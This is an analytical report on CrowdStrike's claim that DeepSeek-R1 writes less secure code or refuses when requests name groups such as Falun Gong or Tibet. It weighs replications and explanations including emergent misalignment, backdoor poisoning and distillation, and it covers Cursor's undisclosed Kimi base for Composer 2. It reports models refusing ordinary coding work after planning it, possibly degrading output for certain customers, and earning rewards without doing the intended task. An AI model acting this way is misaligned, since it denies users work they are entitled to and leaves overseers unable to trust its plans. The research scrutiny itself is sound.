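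However, CrowdStrike used the same 50 tasks for every requester, and comparing requesters task by task removes much of the variation in task difficulty. Miller shows that such pairing can shrink the standard error. A paired analysis might well find stronger evidence than 2.2 standard errors if the mention of Tibet made every task slightly riskier, but the evidence would probably be weaker if the mention affected only a handful of tasks. CrowdStrike could settle this with the results for each task, which it has not published.

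Refusals are the second complication. A 45 percent refusal rate would leave only about 137 of 250 Falun Gong answers to judge, and those might cover a different mix of tasks than the baseline answers do.

CrowdStrike probably left refusals out of its September figure for the Islamic State. Of the published rates, 22.8 percent is exactly 57 out of 250 and 27.2 percent is exactly 68 out of 250, as the design would produce, but no whole number out of 250 gives the Islamic State figure of 42.1 percent. If R1 refused 61 percent of those 250 requests, about 97 answers remained, and the difference between 42.1 and 22.8 percent is about 3.4 standard errors. This is much better evidence than the Tibet result, although many models would treat the Islamic State differently from other clients.

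### The missing comparison

The November headline comparison changes both the place and the kind of system. The 27.2 percent is for an industrial control system in Tibet, while the baseline has no requester. The natural comparison is an industrial control system with no place named, for which the September report seems to give 22.8 percent.

| Comparison | Rise | Relative rise | Standard errors, if answers are independent |
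|---|---|---|---|
| No requester (19%) to control system in Tibet (27.2%) | 8.2 points | 43% | 2.2 |
| Control system (22.8%) to control system in Tibet (27.2%) | 4.4 points | 19% | 1.1 |

On this reading, nearly half of the rise is unrelated to Tibet, and chance could easily explain the rest. This assumes that CrowdStrike scored the code the same way for both reports, which it has not confirmed. Both reports give a 45 percent refusal rate for Falun Gong, which, along with the exact fractions of 250, suggests that they describe the same experiment.

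CrowdStrike says that several phrases produced statistically significant differences from the baseline, and that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. Its post contains no p-value or confidence interval, names no statistical method, and does not mention a correction for multiple comparisons. In the published summary of *Prompted to Fail* (2025), its podcast about the research, the company promises to discuss methodology but also names no test. Researchers who later failed to replicate the result also complained of missing details (gersonkroiz, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*).

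The claim of significance could still be right. If the researchers pooled all 12 kinds of organization, each place or group would have 3,000 answers instead of 250. The standard error of a difference would fall to about one percentage point (before any adjustment for repeated tasks), and even a modest overall effect of mentioning Tibet would be detectable. CrowdStrike already has the data for a table of the nine pooled rates, with refusals listed separately, which would resolve most of the statistical objections.

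Uren (2025) raised a similar complaint a week after the post appeared. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, he called the result "genuinely concerning" but suspected CrowdStrike had picked especially bad cases. He noted that readers had no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet outside industrial control systems, and assumed those figures were less dramatic.

CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its blog promotes Falcon AI Gateway, a product for controlling AI traffic, alongside research such as *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026). Adam Meyers, who heads the team that tested R1, called the finding "a supply-chain risk" rather than a bias, according to Cyber Daily's *DeepSeek more likely to write vulnerabilities into code requests* (2025). This interest does not make the numbers wrong, and CrowdStrike stresses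 in its blog post that R1 does not write insecure code every time a sensitive name appears. But it does make it more important for CrowdStrike to publish a test supporting its claim of significance.

Others reported the result less accurately. Bushell-Embling gave the 43 percent rise as "over 50%". VentureBeat wrote that the flaws in the Uyghur website disappeared when the researchers made a neutral request, but CrowdStrike had reported some flaws in the neutral version, which was about football, as well. Almost a year later, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) gave 27.2 percent as the rate when a request mentioned Tibet, without mentioning the industrial control system. Luria's company, Hirundo, offers to remove such behavior from Chinese models.

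### Refusals after a finished plan

CrowdStrike's best-supported finding is that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and the result does not depend on an AI judge.

CrowdStrike could also read the reasoning that R1 wrote before it refused. In some cases, R1 wrote that Falun Gong was a sensitive group and that helping it "might be against policies", then that it would focus on the technical side. It then wrote a detailed plan, often with system requirements and code snippets, but its final answer was only that it could not assist. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and argues that it must come from the model's weights, because no outside filter was running.

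That argument is sound about the location. The term is less helpful because it suggests that someone built a separate mechanism to stop the model at the last moment. Training that made R1 likely to refuse whenever certain names appeared could have the same effect, even if nobody intended the model to plan the program before refusing.

Other researchers found that R1's political refusals usually look different. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that several other models did not treat as harmful. R1 typically skipped its reasoning. In 97.3 percent of the cases it then gave a stock answer favorable to China, and in the rest it openly refused. The difference may arise because a political question is sensitive from the start, whereas a coding request gives the model an ordinary problem to start working on.

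Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) report a closer parallel in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. For 72 topics, the reasoning addressed the subject but the final answer contained none of its key words. This happened with none of the 20 control topics. However, they used DeepSeek's online service, so a filter outside the model may have contributed. CrowdStrike avoided this uncertainty by testing the raw weights.

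These refusals show that R1's reasoning does not reliably predict what it will do next. A coding agent built on R1 could write a sensible plan for a customer's program and still fail to carry it out, so a developer who reviews only the plans would miss the problem.

### The distilled model and its American base

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of R1 with 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made it by distillation, which means training an existing model to imitate a stronger model's answers. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) identifies the existing model as Llama 3.3, from the American company Meta. CrowdStrike reports that its findings for the full R1 largely held for the distilled version, which often had "even more extreme biases".

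If that is right, the bias reached an American model solely through training on R1's example answers, without any of R1's weights. A company that checked where its base model was first trained would trace this model to Meta and could wrongly conclude that it had avoided any problem with Chinese models.

The evidence for the stronger bias is weak, though, because CrowdStrike gave no triggered rates for the distilled model. Random variation is also larger at the higher baseline. The difference between two configurations has a standard error of about 4.4 points at a baseline of 43 percent, compared with 3.5 points at 19 percent. With 120 configurations, some larger swings would appear in the distilled model even if no name had any effect on either model.

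Studies of political censorship in the same distilled model disagree. Naseh and colleagues gave it the 10,030 prompts that the full R1 had censored, and it censored only 0.15 percent of them. Rager and colleagues instead used an automated search for topics that a model refuses to discuss, and found refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. If Naseh and colleagues are closer to the truth, the model lost nearly all of its visible censorship but kept or even strengthened its bias in code. Political questions would then be a poor test for weak code, and the result would count against the idea that the bias in code simply follows from the censorship.

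Distillation can pass on political behavior. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 distillation examples and trained a small Qwen model on them. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects.

The country where a base model was first trained is therefore an unreliable indicator of where its later versions' behaviors came from. Llama 3.3 is American, but the answers used to distill it came from a Chinese model, and a company anywhere could train the result further and release it under its own name. To find out where a behavior might have come from, a buyer needs the history of every training stage, including which other models generated the training examples.

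## A failed replication and the competing explanations

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and failed. They did the work under Neel Nanda in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Kroiz, who posts on the forum LessWrong as gersonkroiz, described the attempt there, probably in January 2026. (Kroiz's profile lists it after *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, which Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) published on January 1.)

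They took four approaches:

- They repeated CrowdStrike's design on a smaller scale, with 20 tasks and five answers to each. A language model scored the code from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as vulnerable.
- They replaced the score with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection.
- They ran 282 prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, and graded the code with static analysis, meaning software that scans a program for known insecure patterns without running it.
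- They set security aside and checked whether DeepSeek-R1 became a worse programmer, using problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and repository tasks of their own.

The three security tests compared two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers with a control phrase and showed no noticeable difference. In the programming test, R1 solved the problems normally, even when the prompt was far more hostile to the Chinese Communist Party.

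One of those prompts described a maker of water-treatment controls that promotes Falun Gong and wants to take over every Chinese company in its industry. R1 still did the work, and started refusing only when the prompt also linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". This is hard to reconcile with the 45 percent refusal rate that CrowdStrike reported for Falun Gong. The tasks and wording were different, and the host may have been too, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that R1's refusals depend on more than whether a prompt mentions Falun Gong.

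Kroiz and Singh wrote that their failure to replicate the result might be due to their approach. They noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its experiment and that they had no background in security, which would have helped them write instructions for the grader. They published mainly to warn anyone else planning a replication.

### The 85 percent baseline

A commenter on the post noticed that a chart in the project's code repository showed a vulnerability rate of 85 percent for R1 with no trigger in the prompt. CrowdStrike's figure for the same model was 19 percent. The commenter first suspected that the tasks were too hard or that the grader was raising false alarms. Kroiz called this a fair critique but replied that several other versions of the tasks and of the grader's instructions had not seemed any better.

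The commenter, who does web development but is not a security specialist, then read R1's answers to the prompts without triggers and agreed with the grader. The commenter called the code "wildly insecure" and blamed DeepSeek rather than the experiment, but added that trigger words might make it slightly worse.

The difference between 19 and 85 percent is much larger than any effect CrowdStrike reported for a requester, so the two teams were clearly measuring different things. They used different tasks and may have used different cutoffs for counting code as flawed. CrowdStrike did not publish its cutoff, but if it counted only scores of 4 and 5, it would have found a lower rate than Kroiz and Singh even in identical code. The cutoff can also hide an effect. If a customer's name turned moderate flaws into severe ones, scores would rise from 3 to 5, but a test that counts every score of 3 or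 higher would show no change.

A high baseline also leaves less room for a rise. Suppose that mentioning Tibet multiplies the odds of a flaw by the same factor whatever the baseline. CrowdStrike's rates of 19 and 27.2 percent give this factor:

$$\frac{0.272/0.728}{0.19/0.81} \approx 1.6$$

The same factor raises a baseline of 85 percent to about 90 percent, an increase of 5 points instead of 8.2. With 100 independent answers for each requester, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so a test would detect the increase only about one time in five.

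The CyberSecEval test had more answers. If R1 answered each of the 282 prompts once per condition, and if CrowdStrike's rates applied, the test would have detected the difference a little under two times in three. This makes it the most informative of the failures, but static analysis misses some flaws. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) read 90 programs from six kinds of task in which two scanners had flagged nothing. They judged 24 of them vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 that should have guarded against cross-site scripting. A scanner that misses a kind of flaw entirely can't detect a difference between customers in how often it occurs.

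The replication therefore neither confirms nor refutes CrowdStrike's result, since all four approaches could have missed an effect of a few points. But it is evidence against the large, easily triggered collapse in R1's programming that some press coverage implied.

### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to explain the variation it had found. If the variation is not due to chance, there are at least five possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

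| Explanation | Same effect for an obscure, uncontroversial place? | Same effect in Western models? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | No | No | Training data, records or testimony |
| Emergent misalignment | No | Not for these names | Training a clean model to censor, then checking its code |
| Scarcer training data | Yes | Yes | Adding little-known places with no political charge |
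| Partly suppressed refusal | No | Only for customers they tend to refuse | Comparing answers whose reasoning does and does not mention sensitivity |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant words | Yes, in either direction | Yes, in either direction | Adding many neutral phrases |

CrowdStrike's list of requesters can't separate the first two columns, sensitivity and obscurity, very well. Its only politically neutral place is the United States, which is probably also the place R1's training data covers most. Tibet is both more politically sensitive and more obscure. Adding a neutral but more obscure place, such as Uruguay or Botswana, would have helped.

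### Sabotage and the "core socialist values" rule

Some politicians took the result as evidence of intent. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, told Politico it showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren thought this was not entirely justified on technical grounds.

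The published results fit sabotage poorly. In the September report, American customers received the most secure code, although the United States is the most obvious target for a Chinese saboteur. One of CrowdStrike's two examples, the payment program for a Tibetan bank, was not valid PHP, whereas a saboteur would want a working program that the victim would install. Neither point rules out sabotage, since two examples and a few averages are weak evidence about what someone might have hidden elsewhere in the model.

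DeepSeek has a more ordinary reason to train its models on political subjects. Article 4.1 of China's interim rules on generative AI requires such services to "adhere to core socialist values". According to CrowdStrike, the rules also ban material that might encourage people to overthrow the state, harm national security or divide the country, and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities.

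These provisions govern the content a service may produce. They explain R1's refusals quite directly, but could explain insecure code only as a side effect of the training DeepSeek used to comply. Other Chinese developers face the same rules, so their models might show the same side effect. Booz Allen's later comparison of five models is relevant to that prediction.

### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike favors the explanation that political training had such a side effect through emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in many other ways. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning.

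The team then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was 47.4 percent, lower than before the training.

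As controls, Betley's team trained one model on secure answers to the same requests, and another on the same insecure answers but with users explicitly asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The team concluded that insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment, and suggested that the original model had learned something about the intentions behind giving such code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

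Models other than GPT-4o also show the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The scores are based on 30 answers to each of the eight questions.

But Betley's experiment found that training on insecure code led to broad misbehavior, while CrowdStrike's explanation is that political training led to insecure code. Evidence for the first effect doesn't establish the second. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides part of the missing evidence. It describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets of answers produced more misalignment than insecure code did, so the bad training need not involve programming. The paper measured misalignment in general,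 though, not whether the model's code became less secure.

CrowdStrike's explanation also has to account for why R1 writes normal code until a sensitive name appears. Dubiński and colleagues show how that could happen. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave some when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea, even though none of them asked for a recipe. Its answers were misaligned 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

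They found the same pattern with insecure code. When they mixed it with ordinary helpful answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at most 2.1 percent of the time in the standard test, even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code. When they asked the model to format its answers like code, the rate rose to 43.3 percent. They also reproduced the mixing effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from the company that made R1.

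Political names could have the same role in R1 that fish had in the recipe experiment. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the fish recipes would have poisoned the user, whereas censorship training mostly teaches a model to evade a question or repeat an official position. CrowdStrike's explanation depends on whether such examples would teach a model ill will toward Tibetans or only caution about the subject, and the company's experiment can't determine which.

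A fairly simple experiment could test this. Naseh and colleagues used 30 censored answers about Taiwan to make a small Qwen model censor the subject. Someone could give that model and an otherwise identical uncensored model the same programming tasks for a Taiwanese customer, then compare the code. If emergent misalignment is the explanation, R1 should also misbehave in other ways when a sensitive name appears, for example by giving a Tibetan user worse medical advice. If only the code gets worse, a narrower explanation is more likely.

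The most relevant result for companies that train a base model further comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples after the insecure code. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared in the standard test. They were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for code-like formatting, though still only 0.41 percent of answers. The later training had removed most of the misalignment, but a standard test would have missed the rest.

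### Scarce data or a suppressed refusal

R1's training data may contain little text about software projects in Tibet. The model could then write code for them that resembles code from small, informal projects, which tend to have weaker security. This explanation requires no political training. If it is right, code for any little-known place should be worse, including code from Western models, and the programs should fail more ordinary tests as well as more security tests.

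Taiwan is a problem for this explanation. It has one of the world's largest technology industries, so R1's training data presumably includes a great deal about it, yet the September report listed Taiwan among the customers that received weaker code. Without a figure for Taiwan, it is hard to know how strongly this counts against the explanation. Scarce training data also can't explain why R1 refuses to help Falun Gong, so the refusals would need a separate cause.

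A partly suppressed refusal would explain both the refusals and the flawed code. R1 sometimes hesitated over Falun Gong in its reasoning before it refused. When it did write the program, the same hesitation might have made its answer shorter or less careful. As this explanation predicts, the customer with the highest published refusal rate, the Islamic State at 61 percent, also had the highest published rate of flawed code.

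Suppressed refusals could also explain the failed replication. Kroiz and Singh's repository prompts rarely triggered refusals, so few suppressed refusals would have been there to make the code worse. This is a guess, but CrowdStrike could test the underlying idea without new experiments because it has R1's reasoning for every answer. If suppressed refusals are the cause, code written for the same customer should be worse when the reasoning mentions that the customer is sensitive and about normal when it doesn't.

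Another test would use R1-1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity trained further to remove its political censorship. If the code gap shrank along with the refusals, that would favor this explanation over scarce data. Emergent misalignment could still explain the result, since the extra training could weaken that too. Naseh and colleagues suspect that R1-1776 retains some political bias.

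### Irrelevant words

The most mundane possible explanation is that almost any extra phrase changes a model's code a little. Some of CrowdStrike's test prompts also combined phrases that didn't fit together, such as a request for code for a healthcare provider "in the context of the South China Sea disputes". *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that models write more vulnerable code as prompts become less clear, complete and consistent. An awkward phrase might therefore make code less secure even if it isn't political.

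Two studies from 2026 directly tested the effect of irrelevant context. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran asked seven models for programs in nine security-sensitive categories, first in neutral terms and then for eight sectors such as energy, defense and nuclear power. Six of the models produced code they could analyze.

| Version of the prompt | Programs flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
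| Neutral | 33 of 235 | 14.0% |
| Sector's vocabulary only | 259 of 1,958 | 13.2% |
| Full description of the sector | 223 of 1,959 | 11.4% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and no sector stood out. The middle row is the fairest comparison with the neutral prompts, because the full descriptions also changed details of the tasks. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of about 5.5 points to a rise of about 4, so a small effect is still possible. CrowdStrike's figures suggest that naming an industrial control system, without a place, raised R1's rate by 3.8 points, so the two results are only just compatible.

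*SecDrift* is less informative about R1 itself, which produced code for only 43 percent of the prompts, even though none of them was political. The low rate may be partly due to the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, which a model that reasons at length can reach before it starts writing the program. A count of R1's refusals therefore has to exclude answers that were cut off at the limit.

In the other study, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) described the user instead of the customer. They gave two models contest problems along with one of 18 descriptions of the programmer's nationality, gender and experience, and collected more than 35,000 programs. Although these details should not have affected the results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.54 percentage points fewer problems on average, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B improved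 by 3.4 to 5.7 points with every description.

General sensitivity to wording would produce effects like these, a few points in opposite directions, and they are not much smaller than CrowdStrike's 8.2 points for Tibet. But they concern whether the code worked, rather than whether it was secure. Gupta and colleagues found no systematic pattern in security, though contest problems test security poorly because they rarely involve passwords, databases or web pages.

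## Cursor's Composer 2 and the disclosure of its base, March to December 2026

Findings about an open-weight model help a coding agent's customers only if they know which model the agent was built on. In March 2026, users of Cursor, one of the most popular coding tools, found out by accident that its new model was built on a Chinese one.

Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19 and advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence". The launch post credited the improvement to Cursor's "first continued pretraining run" but did not name the base model, Kimi K2.5. The comparison charts also left out Kimi K2.5, according to cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*. Including it would have shown how much Cursor's own training had added.

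Within hours, a developer who posts on X as Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a program that displays it, and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". VentureBeat reports that Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection in its previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it in Composer 2 as well. Customers therefore had little time to check the identifier themselves.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the Kimi base the same day. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, said it was "a miss" not to have mentioned it in the launch post. On March 20, Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced, saying it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". Moonshot added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, under an authorized commercial partnership.

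At first, several Moonshot employees posted that Cursor had not come to them for a license, then deleted the posts, according to deepakness in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*. The license allows commercial use, but the maker of a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the Kimi name. A customer quoted this condition in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have met the attribution requirement at launch.

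Fireworks ran the model for Cursor, so the use of Moonshot's weights does not mean that customers' code went to Moonshot. It remains unclear what Composer 2 inherited from those weights.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Later in March, Cursor published its technical report, which names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor compared it with two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5, on three tests of its own. These measured how well each model answered factual questions about programming, kept track of a file through many edits, and predicted Cursor's private code.

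| Candidate | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | File-tracking error (lower is better) | Prediction error on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 won two of the three tests, but Cursor picked Kimi K2.5, citing its strong general performance and how efficiently it ran on Cursor's systems. Cursor deliberately ignored benchmarks for coding agents at this stage, since RL can drastically change a model's agentic skills. None of the three tests measured whether a candidate wrote secure code.

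Cursor began with continued pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. It used sequences of 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then extended them to 256,000 so that the model could handle long files and sessions, and finished with a short round of SFT on selected coding tasks. To test whether continued pretraining helps in later training, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, followed by SFT and identical RL. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in RL.

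The last stage was large-scale agentic RL. Cursor adjusted all of the model's weights and never trained on the same task twice. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine with a complete development environment. Cursor kept a copy of its product's servers for training, so that the model would train with much the same tools it would use for customers. When a session grew too long for the model to handle at once, the model summarized its work and continued from the summary. The final reward applied to the summaries as well as the code.

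That reward depended on whether the code was correct, how concise it was, and whether it followed software engineering principles. Cursor added smaller rewards and penalties for coding style, communication and poor use of tools, such as writing a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. Another penalty rose with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, steeply at first and then more gently, which pushed the model to finish easy tasks quickly without cutting hard ones short.

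Cursor does not mention security as part of the reward, though it might count as a software engineering principle. Cursor's extra evaluations cover ambiguous requests, instructions, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions, but the report contains no test for vulnerabilities, differences in output between requesters, or anything inherited from Kimi K2.5. Cursor may have run security tests, but customers can't rely on unpublished results.

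Cursor watched for odd behavior during RL. It noticed, for instance, that the model had started to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments or do everything through the command line, and it occasionally added rewards to correct such habits. Such monitoring would probably reveal that the model wrote weaker code for certain customers only if those customers appeared in the RL tasks. Cursor's main benchmark, CursorBench, is unlikely to reveal it, because the benchmark's tasks come from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers.

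### A quarter of the compute

When Robinson confirmed the base, he said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) also reports this figure. If the figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on Kimi K2.5. The technical report doesn't give the compute totals needed to check this.

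The compute figure is a fair answer to the charge that Cursor merely put its name on someone else's model. It is a poor guide to what Composer 2 inherited, because training does not replace a model's behavior in proportion to the compute used. Cursor started from Moonshot's weights and adjusted them, so Composer 2 cannot be divided into a quarter that came from Kimi K2.5 and three quarters that did not.

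The amount of correction a model receives per unit of compute also varies widely between training stages. In continued pretraining, the model gets an error signal for nearly every token it reads. In agentic RL, it may make hundreds of tool calls before it receives a final reward, and much of the compute is used to generate these attempts, which does not itself change the weights. Cursor has not said whether its three-quarters figure includes the compute used for generation.

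The content of training data can also matter more than its quantity. In poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a tiny share of the data was enough to create a backdoor, and training aimed at the unwanted behavior weakened the backdoor much faster than ordinary training did.

Composer 2's own scores make a similar point. The report compares it with Kimi K2.5 on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
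|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The same training raised the score by 25.3 points on CursorBench, which closely resembles the training environment. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bug fixes, the gain was 8.6 points over Cursor's measurement of Kimi K2.5 but only 0.7 over Moonshot's. The measured effect of Cursor's training therefore differs across the three tests, none of which covers security.

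RL raised both Composer 2's average score and the score of its best attempt out of several, which is decent evidence that the model learned to solve new problems. Cursor uses this result to dispute, for Composer 2, some researchers' argument that RL mostly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already reach. But a model can learn new skills and still keep old behaviors, and one part of Cursor's method favors keeping them. During RL, Cursor penalized the model for moving too far from a reference model, which in this kind of training is usually an earlier version of the same model. The penalty keeps training stable, but it also discourages changes that don't increase the reward.

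A long training run can still weaken inherited behavior by accident, as happened to the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama. Cursor trained on far more material than most persistence experiments use, so Composer 2 may not have kept all of Kimi K2.5's behaviors. Testing this would require giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers, ideally including copies of the model saved after each stage of training. Cursor is the only company known to be able to run the test with those copies.

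### From Composer 2.5 to Grok

Cursor openly named the base of its next model. Its announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, lists "Built on Kimi K2.5" among the model's features and states that it starts from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2. According to handyai's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor released the model on May 18, and its own training accounted for 85 percent of the compute. That would be about 5.7 times the compute Moonshot used, compared with three times for Composer 2. If Cursor calculated its share the same way for both models, it nearly doubled its own training compute.

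Much of the extra training was reinforcement learning. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before and added written feedback to shape behaviors such as tool use and communication style. It also mentions cases where the model earned rewards in synthetic environments without doing what its developers meant. The announcement does not mention security or inherited behavior.

In the same post, Cursor wrote that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, using ten times as much total compute. A model trained from scratch has no base, so it cannot inherit anything from another developer's weights. The Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 reported in *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told a conference in June that the new model would have more than 1.5 trillion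 parameters and would no longer start from Kimi.

By then, SpaceX was buying Cursor for $60 billion in stock. In July, SpaceX's AI division launched Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX completed the purchase in August. On November 30, it renamed the product Grok Build and kept Cursor's harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

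By early November, Grok had already replaced Composer in Cursor's marketing. The model menu on the company's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and not Composer, and most of the demonstrations used Grok 4.7. Cursor's current in-house model therefore almost certainly does not start from Kimi K2.5, and probably has no outside base. This assumes that Grok 4.5 was the model Cursor had described as trained from scratch, and that Grok 4.7 comes from it or from another of SpaceX's own models. Both are likely, but neither company seems to have published an account of Grok 4.7's training as detailed as the one for Composer 2.

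A coding model built without Kimi's weights could still inherit Kimi's behaviors through its training data. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, had American weights but learned from a Chinese model's answers. Grok could inherit behaviors in a similar way, on a smaller scale, if its training data included sessions in which Composer had written the code.

Some customers may also still be using Chinese models through the product. On November 20, two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a months-long investigation into Chinese AI models in American companies. Cursor had told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models "because of geopolitical risk", according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. This suggests that Cursor had not yet phased them out. AlternativeTo's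 *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) notes that Grok Build's terminal tool supports several open-weight models alongside those of Anthropic and Google. Whether a customer is using a Chinese model therefore depends on which model they select.

### Why buyers want to know, and the case for open bases

Customers who don't know an agent's base can't tell which published research applies to it. A couple of months after Composer 2 launched, the consulting firm Booz Allen released code-security tests that included Kimi K2.5, and Composer 2's users could see that the results might apply to them. They would have had no reason to read the results if Fynn had not looked at the traffic and Cursor had stayed silent. Users of Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 still can't make this connection, because the technical report does not identify a base for either model.

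Buyers, especially those who work for a government, may also have rules about where their software comes from. VentureBeat suggests that they ask suppliers which model is inside a product and whether the supplier is complying with that model's license. It also suggests that Cursor stayed silent because a Chinese base was awkward for some customers and because the company's valuation of nearly $30 billion depended partly on investors seeing it as an AI research laboratory. Sanger's admission does not establish whether that was the motive.

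It is hard to tell how many other companies are in Cursor's position. VentureBeat thinks there are probably many, but gives no count. Xinhua's figure for the Chinese share of downloads does not help much, since most downloads never become commercial products. In the same article, VentureBeat reports that CodeRabbit, Factory and Greptile, which make coding or code-review agents, are adopting Nemotron 3 Super, an American open-weight model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They may use it without training it further.

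The case for building on open weights, including Chinese ones, is strong. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, the same as Composer 2. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which cozypet puts at roughly five times the price. A small company could hardly afford to train a comparable model from scratch.

American alternatives were also limited in March. The investor Tunguz calculated that leading American open models were on average eight months old, compared with seven weeks for Chinese ones. OpenAI's largest open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, about a sixth as many as Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat argues that this is too few for long coding sessions, but Cursor did not give that as a reason for its choice.

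Open bases also have the advantage that outsiders can inspect them. CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1's weights, so it could test the model without any outside filter, which it could not have done with a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. A buyer who avoids every Chinese open-weight model in favor of a closed one may therefore have less evidence about how the model behaves. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA publishes the training data and RL recipes as well as the weights.

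Inspecting a base model helps a buyer only if the seller names the base. Composer's own weights are not public, so researchers can examine Kimi K2.5 but cannot learn from it which of its behaviors Cursor's training removed or what that training added.

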